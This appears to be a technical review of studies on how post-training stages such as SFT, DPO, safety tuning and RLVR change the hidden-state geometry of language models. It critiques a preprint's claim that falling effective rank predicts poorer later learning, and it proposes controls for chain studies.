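| LoRA overlap | −0.999 | 65.0 |
| CKA | 0.989 | 63.6 |
| Number of stages | −0.985 | 59.0 |

The actual score is 65.2, so four measures predict it to within half a point. Rounding the published ranks to two decimals can shift a prediction by about 0.3 points, so the differences between rank, LoRA overlap and logit entropy are not meaningful. CKA is off by 1.6 points, but it is hard to say whether that error is meaningful without knowing the spread between seeds.

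The refresh moved every measure at once, almost back to its level after code SFT. It also changed the data, so if the future task resembles general instructions, some of the recovery may come from practice on similar text, with rank rising as a side effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that correlations are not enough and that the strongest evidence would come from interventions that control target performance, total tokens and adapter capacity. The refresh row on its own lacks these controls.

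Comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next also removes the shared trend. Maths SFT and safety SFT each lowered effective rank by 0.05, but the future-task score fell by 2.6 points after maths SFT and 4.2 after safety SFT. Logit entropy fell by 0.24 and 0.53 in the same two stages, which matches the scores better. Four changes are far too few to decide which measure is better, but they suggest that safety SFT affected later learning in a way that effective rank did not capture.

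Liu and colleagues planned a larger test, a regression that predicts the future-task score from effective rank, anisotropy, CKA, logit entropy and LoRA overlap together. It gives each model family and each sequence its own baseline, and tests whether these measures improve the prediction beyond what the current target score, validation loss and total number of tokens provide. This is the right question, but in the Qwen chain rank and anisotropy have a correlation of −0.998, so a regression cannot separate their effects. Adding more checkpoints from the same chain would help little, because they share a training history. The sample size should therefore be counted in chains, and five models and four sequences give at most twenty.

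### The results by model and domain

The paper also gives results for several domains. In the table below, the first number is the future-task score, averaged over three seeds. The number in parentheses is a collapse index that combines several measures, and higher values mean more compression. Where there is no number in parentheses, the paper's table gives only the score.

| Model | General | Maths | Code | Safety | Long reasoning |
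|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 67.8 | 62.2 (0.46) | 63.0 (0.41) | 58.9 (0.58) | 60.4 (0.52) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.5 | 63.8 (0.42) | 64.7 (0.38) | 60.2 (0.54) | 62.0 (0.49) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.2 | 66.4 (0.39) | 67.1 (0.34) | 63.1 (0.50) | 64.7 (0.45) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 72.0 (0.31) | 72.4 (0.28) | 67.0 (0.41) | 69.1 (0.36) |
| Mistral-7B | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

In all four models that have an index, code has the least compression and the best score, followed by maths, long reasoning and safety. Qwen2.5-7B shows less compression than Qwen2.5-1.5B in every domain. But the index is a poor guide to scores when comparing different models. TinyLlama on code and Qwen2.5-7B on safety both have an index of 0.41, but they score 63.0 and 67.0 respectively.

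It is unclear how these results relate to the chain. If each column stands for the kind of stage the model has just finished, the scores don't match. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 71.2 after general SFT here but 69.4 in the chain, where even the base model scores only 71.0. Each column could instead stand for the domain of the texts and the future task used in the test. The low safety scores might then only mean that the safety task is harder or scored differently, and we could infer little from the ordering about what safety training does to a model.

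### Is an effective rank of 0.74 plausible?

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536-dimensional hidden states, so an effective rank of 0.74 corresponds to about 1,137 directions in use. That is very high for a pretrained language model, in which a few directions usually account for much of the variance.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two formulas that researchers often treat as one. Effective rank uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, while RankMe, in its original form, uses the singular values of the hidden-state matrix. If the mean has been subtracted, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which reduces the relative differences between large and small directions. For the eigenvalues (7, 1, 1, 1), effective rank is 2.56 and the square-root version is 3.58. Papers do not always use the names consistently. Li and colleagues, for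 example, call their measure RankMe but define it with covariance eigenvalues.

Wang computed both for Qwen3-0.6B before any further training. As fractions of its 1,024 dimensions, they were:

| Hidden states | Effective rank | Original RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, as the model produces them | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Layer 14, every vector rescaled to the same length | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Last layer, as the model produces them | 0.19 | 0.75 |
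| Last layer, every vector rescaled to the same length | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In the unscaled states of layer 14, a single direction held 99.5% of the variance because a few tokens had very large activations. Effective rank was therefore already close to 1 in a healthy model and could hardly fall further.

Liu and colleagues found a value of 0.74 for their base model, which is far above all four effective ranks and close to three of the four RankMe values. They may have used singular values, although a different model, layer or set of texts could also explain some of the gap. A drop from 0.74 to 0.58 in RankMe is not the same as an equal drop in effective rank, so readers need to know which formula was used before comparing either number with another model's rank.

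The drop in Liu and colleagues' chain is also surprisingly large, at ten times what Wang measured in a deliberately damaged model. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B with a learning rate 15 times too high. The model's loss on held-out text rose to between 3.1 and 3.3, compared with about 2.5 in normal training, but RankMe with the mean subtracted fell by at most 1.6% of the number of dimensions. However, Wang measured the last layer, while Liu and colleagues found the strongest narrowing in the middle and late layers, so the two results may differ less than they appear to.

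Anisotropy raises a similar doubt. In Wang's normal runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 without centring, and with centring it should be close to zero. The values in the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain, 0.08 to 0.19, do not clearly match either version.

### How much weight the paper can bear

Another reason for caution is that the text says the score on the target task rises monotonically along the chain, but the results show it falling from 67.5 to 66.9 at one point. This may be a small slip, but it matters because the paper's argument depends on a contrast between a model that keeps improving at its current task and one that becomes harder to train.

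The paper describes many sensible checks, including reversing the order of maths and code, comparing each stage with general SFT on the same number of tokens, and adding adapters that do nothing to see whether they produce the same signal. However, the main table of robustness checks gives the "expected interpretation" of each check but not its result. The tables also give no regression coefficients or confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues plot separate seeds in a figure and call the trend stable across them, but they don't report how much rank improves prediction beyond validation loss alone.

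The paper describes a reproducibility package with the exact commands and configuration files for every main experiment. Anyone with the scripts could quickly resolve several of these doubts by checking which formula produced 0.74, which layers the chain's single rank value covers and what the domain columns mean. An independent replication of the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain would be even more useful, and it should not need much compute for a model this small. The measurements by Li and colleagues and by Wang are the nearest outside comparisons here, but neither repeats the chain.

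The preprint's experimental design is good, but for now its results are only suggestive. The broad pattern may well be right for the chains tested, but the published tables are too limited to establish how strongly rank predicts later learning. They also show a change in the opposite direction from Li and colleagues' results for Tülu 3.1, where representations widened during the SFT and DPO stages.

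### Separating a stage from its place in the chain

In the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain, the future-task score drops most after safety SFT, the last stage before the refresh. The cause could be the safety data, the stage's position in the chain (fourth), or the code stage just before it. Training the stages in several orders can separate these explanations.

The order of training stages can make a large difference to a model's safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how often models comply with harmful requests from the HarmBench test after fine-tuning on a chain of ordinary tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 5.8%. After the same kinds of training in different orders, its rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, and orders with question answering last did worst. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 52.1% and ended between 57.9% and 76.2%. Testing only one order could therefore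 make the problem look mild or severe, depending on the order chosen.

In other settings, order hardly matters. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports results for all six orders of medical, legal and code training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with five seeds per order. With standard LoRA, the average final safety score ranged from 40.5 to 44.9 across orders, and the standard deviation between seeds within an order was 2.0 to 2.5. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), reversing the question answering and summarisation stages changed each score by only 0.1 points. Its stages trained separate adapter blocks, so the second could not overwrite what the first had learned. Liu and colleagues' stages all train one model in turn, and these results are not a safe basis for guessing how much the order of those stages matters.

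Four stages can go in 24 orders, which is more than most teams can afford. Four well-chosen orders already cover a lot:

1. General, maths, safety, code
2. Maths, code, general, safety
3. Code, safety, maths, general
4. Safety, general, code, maths

Four stages can be arranged in four orders so that each stage appears once in each position and comes directly after every other stage exactly once. Testing every checkpoint, including the base model, on one future task with three seeds takes 51 short training runs in addition to the chains. If general SFT has to come first because it teaches the chat format, the remaining three stages have only six possible orders, and a team can run all of them.

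Each stage needs a matched-token control, because changing the order of the stages does not control for the amount of training. The control is a second copy of the same checkpoint, trained on the same number of tokens of general instruction data. If safety SFT lowers effective rank by 0.05 and the control lowers it by 0.03, only 0.02 of the drop can be attributed to the safety data. The learning rate and number of steps should also match, since either can change how far the weights move.

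Wang's experiments show how to set up such a comparison. For each of three seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps, saved the weights and optimiser state, and started every later branch from that point, so differences between branches cannot come from their earlier history. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a related control for the last part of pretraining. One model trains on a general corpus and then on safety text, another trains on the same two corpora in reverse order, and both then go through the same post-training recipe. Because the content and token count are the same, a difference in how the two models respond to post-training points to the order of the corpora as the cause.

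### Why rank and the current score are not enough

A chain study could find a clear link between rank and later learning even though another measure explains the later learning better. Loss on held-out text is the obvious alternative to test, since it takes little compute and needs no labels. In Wang's experiments, an alarm based on five measures of the hidden states detected every kind of damage within 60 steps, but it beat a simple loss threshold in only one of nine comparisons, by 10 steps. It also went off during normal training in all three held-out runs, because its threshold was set from two seeds, too few to show how much a third healthy run would differ.

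A damaged model can also have a higher effective rank than a healthy one. When Wang trained the model repeatedly on the same eight examples, held-out loss rose to 4.43, compared with 2.53 in normal training, and effective rank was 329, compared with 175. Anyone applying the line from the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain would have expected the most damaged model to have the best prospects. Wang did not test how well these models learned a new task, so this result doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' finding about plasticity.

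Entropy collapse is a second rival explanation. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu trained a 3B coding model on the same SFT data for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then applied reinforcement learning. The best share of problems that the model could solve in ten attempts fell from 0.806 after the shortest SFT to 0.481 after the longest. "Rank" in the title refers to the ranking of checkpoints, not the rank of hidden states. They attribute the drop to the model's answers becoming too uniform, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when its answers all succeed or all fail. This could happen even if the hidden states had not narrowed.

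A model's score on the current task can't replace a test of later learning. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared two versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, one with RLVR and one with a short round of SFT. They then gave both versions on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model scores each token. The RLVR version began distillation at 38.5% accuracy and fell to 28.4%, while the SFT version reached 35.4%.

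The result also suggests that how easily a model learns may depend on the next stage. The RLVR model began only 3.6 points behind its teacher, so it had little to gain from that teacher, but it might have learned well from a different kind of stage. Acikgoz and colleagues also found that a model's entropy alone did not explain why distillation prepared it better than SFT for later RLVR. A chain study with only one future task would miss differences in how well a model learns from different stages.

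### What to record at each checkpoint

A sound chain study should record the following for the base model and after every stage, leaving out only what has no meaning for the base model:

- The eigenvalues of the hidden states on fixed texts, layer by layer, with the exact formula for rank and a note of any centring or rescaling.
- Loss and next-token entropy on the same texts.
- Scores on the current stage's task and on the tasks of earlier stages.
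- Scores on at least two future tasks, before and after a fixed amount of training.
- The number of tokens and steps so far, the learning rate, the distance from the base model and the overlap with earlier weight changes.
- The same measurements for a matched-token control that started from the previous checkpoint.
- The same measurements for other orders of the stages, with each stage in more than one position.
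- Separate results for every seed, with each complete chain counted as one observation.

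## What each kind of stage does to hidden states

The best-documented measurements of SFT show opposite changes in effective rank. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain of Liu and colleagues, effective rank fell after each of the four SFT stages before the refresh.

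The state of the model at the start of a stage may affect rank as much as the data does. General SFT can apparently move rank either way in the same model. In the Qwen chain, rank fell in the first stage and rose in the final refresh stage, though both used general instruction data. The breadth of Tülu's SFT mixture might also widen hidden states, whereas pure maths or pure refusals would narrow them.

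Li and colleagues suggest that SFT spreads the variance of hidden states over more directions because the model memorises individual instruction-answer pairs. If a training step on one example mostly changes the hidden states for that example, each example pushes in its own direction. One could just as easily argue the opposite, that thousands of answers in the same format could all push in one shared direction and concentrate the variance.

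The two studies also differ in how they trained and measured:

- Li and colleagues read the last token in the last layer, while Liu and colleagues read all tokens in every layer.
- Tülu's stages trained all the weights, while Liu and colleagues mostly used LoRA.
- The probe texts were different.
- Tülu 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 1.5 billion.

### Layers and tokens

Li and colleagues tested other layers only in pretraining, and work on SFT gives good reason to doubt that results from one layer hold for the others.

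Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because SFT is the only stage between the base and SFT checkpoints. They averaged the hidden states of each text's tokens into one vector, then computed effective rank at every layer.

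After SFT, OLMo 2 13B had a normalised effective rank of about 0.05 in its middle layers and below 0.01 in the last fifth. The paper describes the last layers as an information bottleneck. The base model has almost the same profile, so the drop mostly reflects how rank varies with depth in this model, rather than heavy compression by SFT.

SFT changed the hidden states mostly near the output. In the 32B model, CKA between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The mean hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 in the last few. Next-token predictions also take shape in these late layers. When Zhao and colleagues predicted the next token directly from intermediate layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was below 5% for the first 50 layers and rose above 60% in the last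 14.

Li and colleagues could still be right despite the near-identical rank profiles, because the formula Zhao and colleagues give for effective rank does not subtract the mean. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions, so their effective rank after centring is 50. If they also share an offset with a squared length of 450, the offset makes up 90% of the total squared length without centring, and the effective rank comes out at about 2. Even a sizeable widening around the mean would hardly show in that figure.

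Training can help most in layers other than those that change most. Zhao and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters in only one segment of OLMo 2 7B at a time, keeping the trainable parameter count nearly constant. With the adapters in one middle segment, the model reached 37.5% on GSM8K's school maths problems, compared with 28% when they were spread over all layers. Training only the first or last segment did worse. A rank measured in the final layer might therefore reflect changes that contribute little to the new skill.

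The choice of tokens could reverse the result in a similar way. If an SFT stage made the hidden states within each answer more alike but pushed those of different answers further apart, all-token rank could fall while last-token rank rose. Measuring both on the same Tülu checkpoints would show whether this happened. Li and colleagues also reran the SFT and DPO stages with Ai2's published settings to get checkpoints from inside each stage. Comparing the final models from that rerun with Ai2's own would give a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs.

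### The same training on different texts

A case far from ordinary post-training shows how much the texts and layers can matter. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series. They divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and assigned each bin a token from the start of the model's vocabulary. The model read a series as a string of these tokens and predicted what came next.

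They computed effective rank in all 28 layers, subtracting the mean and leaving out the first token. After full fine-tuning, the averages over all layers had changed as follows:

| Probe texts | Effective rank before | Effective rank after |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText (encyclopaedia articles) | about 165 | about 25 |
| Time series | about 50 | about 27 |

The model's perplexity on text rose as its rank on text fell, so the 85% drop came with forgetting. On time series, hidden states widened in roughly layers 8 to 17 and narrowed in the early and late layers, a difference that can't be seen in the average. Measuring only the last layer would have shown narrowing, while measuring only layer 13 would probably have shown widening.

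Roger and colleagues trained a copy of the same network from random weights. Its effective rank on time series dropped from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps, and its forecasts improved as the rank fell.

The fall from 165 to 25 is a poor guide to what ordinary SFT does. Roger and colleagues list learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.003, which are 10 to 300 times the rate that Li and colleagues used for SFT on OLMo-2 1B. Training also gave new meanings to vocabulary entries that the model needs for reading text, which may explain some of the fall. The experiment used only one pretrained model.

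In sequential SFT on language tasks, the result also depends on the probe, but less strongly. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trains a model on tasks A, B and C in turn. For each task, it tracks the geometry of the readout, the step that turns hidden states into token scores, for the 300 most frequent training tokens. While the model trained on A, its readout for A became stronger and broader, and its readouts for B and C deteriorated. When training switched to B, the pattern shifted in favour of B.

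If hidden states behave in the same way, the difference in probe texts makes the two results harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues used 15,000 web sequences for their pretraining curves. If they used similar texts for Tülu, rank should have fallen, because those texts had little in common with the SFT data, but it rose. Liu and colleagues found that rank fell even though their corpus includes every domain they trained on, which should have partly protected it.

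### Training method, model size and starting point

LoRA alone is an unlikely explanation. Under full training, rank rose in Tülu but fell in the time-series model, so full training does not guarantee widening. LoRA does not always narrow the hidden states either, since rank rose during the refresh stage of the Qwen chain. The full fine-tuning run by Liu and colleagues is a more direct check.

Model size could account for part of the gap. Liu and colleagues found less compression in Qwen2.5-7B than in the 1.5B version, so an 8B model might also compress less. But that trend would predict only a smaller fall, so it doesn't explain the rise in Tülu.

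Li and colleagues built a small linear model to explain why rank rises and then falls in pretraining. The model learns to sort inputs into classes, some common and some rare, and has fewer dimensions than classes. Training separates the common classes first, and the representations then expand as the model becomes more confident about them. Later, the rare classes separate too, but there is no spare dimension for them, so the model reuses its strongest directions and rank falls. When they made all classes equally common, or gave the model enough dimensions, the final compression disappeared.

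SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, with different token frequencies, so whether an SFT stage widens or narrows the hidden states could depend on how far the model has got in this cycle. This is speculation, but it would fit the Qwen chain, where rank fell in the first general SFT stage and rose in the refresh. Testing it would take little compute. Li and colleagues have already run SFT from a series of OLMo-2 1B pretraining checkpoints for another purpose, so someone could measure rank before and after each run.

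### DPO and other preference optimisation

Li and colleagues explain the rise during DPO by comparing DPO with contrastive learning, a method for training image models. In SimCLR, for example, the model has to match two altered copies of the same picture and tell them apart from copies of other pictures. This requires features that distinguish the pictures, and earlier work on image models found that the representations spread over more directions as training went on.

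DPO gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The score is positive if the model now finds the answer more likely than the frozen reference model does, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}+e^{\hat r(x,y_l)}}$$

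Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is the loss for picking the correct item out of two candidates, so it is a contrastive loss with one negative example.

The algebra is correct, but it is not obvious why DPO should spread out the hidden states of unrelated texts. In SimCLR, the score is the similarity between two representations, so lowering it pushes them apart. In DPO, the score comes from the probability of a whole answer, which the model can lower without spreading its hidden states much. The rejected answer also belongs to the same prompt as the preferred one, so nothing in the loss separates one prompt from another. One test would be to vary the number of rejected answers per prompt. If the contrastive explanation is right, hidden states should spread more as that number grows.

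The same loss can also allow an unwanted change, because it depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training adds the same vector $v$ to every final hidden state. In every context, the raw score of each token $y$ then changes by $w_y\cdot v$, where $w_y$ is that token's row in the output matrix. If the two answers have similar words and lengths, the effects on their scores largely cancel and the loss barely changes.

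*ECHO* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in preference optimisation. The shared vector favours one token, and once the shift is large enough, the model repeats that token uncontrollably. According to *ECHO*, the shift is under way long before problems are noticeable in the output.

This shift can change uncentred cosine similarity, but it doesn't change effective rank if the calculation subtracts the mean. If the hidden states have a total variance of 1 and a mean of length $m$, the average cosine between two of them is roughly $m^2/(m^2+1)$. Increasing $m$ from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the average cosine from about 0.2 to 0.5.

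Liu and colleagues report that preference optimisation increases anisotropy, based on a chain of general SFT, long reasoning and then DPO-style training. This seems to contradict the wider spread of hidden states in Tülu, but the two findings may be compatible. If the increase is in the uncentred cosine, the hidden states could have moved away from the origin while also spreading over more directions, as they did in Tülu. Both effects may be small in short stages. In the repeated Qwen3-1.7B runs of Chen and colleagues, DPO changed the feature graph only slightly more than a new random seed did.

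### Safety tuning

Liu and colleagues provide most of the evidence that safety tuning compresses hidden states. They report that safety tuning creates strong directions associated with refusal templates, concentrates the hidden states of late response tokens and makes next-token predictions more confident. Effective rank also fell during the safety stage of their Qwen chain, though this may be partly because the stage came late in the chain.

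The idea is plausible. Refusals often use the same few phrases, so a safety stage trains the model to produce similar words after very different harmful prompts. One direction in the hidden states that separates "refuse" from "answer" is enough to produce this behaviour.

Such a direction can lower effective rank even if the model loses nothing. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions. Safety tuning then pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart along one of them, which adds 20 to its variance. Effective rank falls from 100 to about 70 and the participation ratio falls from 100 to about 27, although the other 99 directions are unchanged. To find out whether refusals have become more uniform, researchers need to check whether the variance among harmful prompts alone has shrunk.

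Safety data also doesn't necessarily narrow a model's representations when it is part of a broad mixture. Tülu's SFT data included safety prompts, and the model's effective rank still rose.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares the base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 21 emotion categories, including "neutral", Jeong averaged the last-token hidden states over short passages describing it, then subtracted the average over all categories. The distances between a model's 21 resulting vectors show which emotions it represents as similar.

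In five of the six models, the base and instruct maps were nearly the same. The rank correlation between their distances was at least 0.92, reaching 0.985 in Mistral 7B. The exception was Gemma-3 1B, where anisotropy fell from 0.997 to 0.982 and the layer that best separated the emotions moved from 9 to 15. Jeong interprets this to mean that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reorganises only representations that are still immature.

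The result provides little evidence about safety tuning, because what Jeong calls RLHF is the whole difference between a base model and its finished instruct version, including SFT and any other stages the developer used. Twenty-one vectors with their mean subtracted also span at most 20 of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state, so a model could lose many other directions without any change to its emotion map. Jeong measured each model at the layer where its emotions were furthest apart, which could hide narrowing at other layers. Jeong also warns against trusting comparisons that involve models with anisotropy above 0.95, and both versions of Gemma exceed that threshold.

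### Long chains of thought

Long chain-of-thought tuning is usually SFT on answers that contain extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that this tuning creates a direction in the hidden states associated with the reasoning format, mostly in tokens late in the answer. This seems plausible because reasoning traces repeat the same moves, such as restating the problem, checking a step and starting again.

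The usual probe could easily miss this because it reads the last token of a web page, which is not part of a reasoning trace, and because Tülu 3.1 has no separate long-reasoning stage. Olmo 3's Think line does train on reasoning traces, so its checkpoints would be a good place to measure prompt tokens and late reasoning tokens separately.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied individual features, which shows in more detail what reasoning traces do to a model, although they did not measure rank. They trained two copies of each base model, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same maths problems, updating all the weights. The SFT copy learned to reproduce a teacher model's full reasoning, while the RL copy received a reward only for correct final answers.

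They compared the copies using a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the hidden states of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the length of that vector reflects how much the model uses the feature. For each feature they computed

$$\frac{\text{length in the trained model}}{\text{length in the base model}+\text{length in the trained model}}$$

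A feature scores 0.5 if both models use it equally, and 0.8 if its vector is four times as long in the trained model. Most features scored close to 0.5, but SFT produced many above 0.8, including some close to 1 that are almost exclusive to the trained model. A fair number scored close to 0, which means SFT had nearly removed some of the base model's features.

The new features from SFT stabilised early in training. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 most distinctive features at each of five points in an epoch, and the lists overlapped heavily. SFT also sharply reduced performance on some tasks outside mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, while the copy trained with RL scored 76.1%.

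This turnover of features could have widened or narrowed the hidden states. New features could add directions, but many could also lie along directions the model already used, and losing features could remove directions. A large change in features is therefore compatible with both the rise in Tülu and the fall in the Qwen chain.

### RLVR

Although effective rank fell during Tülu's RLVR stage, other measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes hidden states less than SFT does. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, very few features were exclusive to either the RL copy or the model it was compared with. The RL copy's list of most distinctive features also kept changing between checkpoints and stabilised only towards the end.

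A stage can lower rank without adding or removing a feature, just by making strong features stronger or weak ones weaker. Small changes in the strength of existing features could therefore explain both results.

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can gain from reweighting alone. Its method, SphereGate, freezes the model's weights and learns one multiplier, kept between about 0.5 and 2, for each coordinate (or channel) of the hidden state after every layer. Training these multipliers with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the maths problems of MATH-500 from 70.0% to 79.5%. Training all the weights with GRPO raised it to 77.2%.

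Jha and colleagues also identified the channels whose mean activation was far above the median in absolute value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these were about 5% of channels. Removing them raised the model's perplexity from 10 to more than a million, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen channels raised it only to 35. Channels of this kind dominate an eigenvalue spectrum, so changes in them could greatly affect effective rank.

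SFT changed which channels belonged to this group more than GRPO did when both started from the same pretrained model. In a separate GRPO run that started from an SFT checkpoint, channels outside the group changed more, relative to their original size, than those in it. The abstract concludes that RL leaves the large channels "largely intact", but part of this contrast comes from measuring change relative to original size. A channel whose activation moves from 100 to 105 has changed by 5%, while one that moves from 1 to 1.1 has changed by 10%, although the first movement is 50 times as large and matters far more for the variance. The study does not report effective rank, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the fall in Tülu.

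Shi and colleagues looked for the features behind RL's better performance on other tasks. They took questions that the RL copy answered correctly and the base model got wrong, then kept the features that were consistently more active in the RL copy across five tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching them off made the RL copies fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the model and test. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the errors.

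The result supports the idea that RL mainly strengthens features that already exist, but the percentages probably overstate the effect. Because the RL copies started with every selected question right and the base models started with every question wrong, any change in score had to be a fall for the RL copies and a rise for the base models. Random guessing on four-option questions would get about a quarter of them right. Repeating the intervention with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

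The fall in Tülu's rank also still needs to be compared with run-to-run noise, which was large enough to hide any effect of Chen and colleagues' short GRPO runs.

### The measurements by stage

In the table below, confidence refers to how likely the same direction of change is in another model that goes through a similar stage.

| Stage | Direction of change | Study | What it measured | Confidence |
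|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, broad mixture | Effective rank rose | Li and colleagues | Last token, last layer; Tülu 3.1 8B | Low; the Qwen chain contradicts it |
| SFT, general, maths and code | Effective rank fell | Liu and colleagues | All tokens, all layers, mostly LoRA; detailed figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B | Low; Tülu contradicts it |
| SFT | Rank profile almost unchanged; last layers moved most | Zhao and colleagues | Average over tokens, mean not subtracted; OLMo 2 and Mistral | Moderate for where the change occurs, low for rank |
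| Fine-tuning on time series | Rank fell sharply on text; middle layers widened on time series | Roger and colleagues | All tokens except the first, all layers; Qwen3-0.6B | Low for ordinary SFT |
| DPO | Effective rank rose | Li and colleagues | Last token, last layer; Tülu 3.1 8B | Low; one model |
| Preference optimisation | Anisotropy rose | Liu and colleagues | Cosine similarity, after a long-reasoning stage | Low |
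| Preference optimisation | All final hidden states shifted together | *ECHO* | Final hidden state | Moderate that it can happen, low for how often |
| Safety tuning | Effective rank fell; late response tokens concentrated | Liu and colleagues | All tokens and separate spans, mostly LoRA | Low |
| Base to instruct, all stages together | Little change in five of six models | Jeong | 21 emotion vectors, one layer per model | Moderate for emotions, none for overall rank |
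| Long chain-of-thought tuning | Late reasoning tokens concentrated | Liu and colleagues | Separate token spans | Low |
| RLVR | Effective rank fell | Li and colleagues | Last token, last layer; Tülu 3.1 8B | Low to moderate |
| RL compared with SFT | Fewer features gained or lost | Shi and colleagues | Crosscoder features; Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate |
| GRPO compared with SFT | Fewer changes in which channels are unusually large | Jha and colleagues | Average channel activations; Qwen2.5-1.5B | Low to moderate |

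## How to check whether successive stages change the same directions

In the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain, the LoRA overlap score rose from 0.24 to 0.51 while effective rank fell. Liu and colleagues propose that the two are connected because each stage changes the weights in a small set of directions, and if later stages keep reusing that set, the hidden states stretch along it. One can test this idea by checking the algebra behind it and by examining the weights of published models.

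### From a weight change to a stretched cloud

If a stage changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the hidden state of a token $x$ moves by about $J(x)\Delta\theta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights. A rank-16 LoRA update to a single linear layer can move that layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. Later layers can spread that movement over more directions, but Liu and colleagues assume that most of it stays in a small subspace.

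Write the movements of all the probe tokens as the rows of a matrix $G$, with the mean subtracted. With $\bar H$ for the centred hidden states before the stage, the covariance after it is

$$\Sigma_t=\Sigma_{t-1}+\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\bar H^{\top}G+G^{\top}\bar H\right)+\frac{1}{n-1}G^{\top}G$$

The last term is the covariance of the movements themselves. If several stages move the hidden states in the same directions, this term adds variance in those directions at each stage. The largest eigenvalues then grow faster than the rest, and the participation ratio falls.

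For example, variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a participation ratio of 3.33. A stage that adds 4 to the variance in the first direction lowers the ratio to 2.51, and a second stage that does the same lowers it to 2.05.

Liu and colleagues consider a future task whose classes differ along a unit vector $v$. The variance of the hidden states along $v$ is $\sigma_v^2=v^{\top}\Sigma_t v$. They estimate that the number of examples a linear classifier needs to learn the task is proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$, so reducing the variance to a quarter would quadruple that number.

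### A smaller share is not a smaller variance

In the example, the two stages cut the fourth direction's share of the variance from 10% to 5.6%, but its variance is still 1. A task that depends on this direction needs as many examples as before, although the participation ratio has dropped by more than a third. Rank depends only on each direction's share of the variance, while the estimate $1/\sigma_v^2$ depends on the absolute size of the variance.

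This gap is general. The last term of the expansion, $\lVert Gv\rVert^2/(n-1)$, is never negative, so it can't reduce the variance along any direction $v$. If the stage doesn't move the hidden states along $v$, the cross terms are also zero and $\sigma_v^2$ stays the same. So repeated growth in a few directions can lower the rank, but it can't make a task harder in the way the estimate describes. Liu and colleagues write that collapse reduces the variance of many small directions, but their derivation only shows the large ones growing.

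The opposite mismatch is also possible. If training made every centred hidden state ten times shorter, rank would stay the same, but the estimated number of examples needed would be a hundred times larger. That increase would apply only to a classifier with limited weights, because an unrestricted least-squares classifier could make its weights ten times larger and produce the same predictions.

### When the share matters after all

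One reason shares of variance matter is that gradient descent uses a single step size for all directions. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, limits that step size, because a larger step would overshoot. For a linear classifier with a step size of $1/\lambda_1$, each step multiplies the error along a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $1-\lambda/\lambda_1$. With variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it takes about 8 steps to cut the error along the fourth direction to a tenth. If the first variance is 12 instead of 4, it takes about 26.

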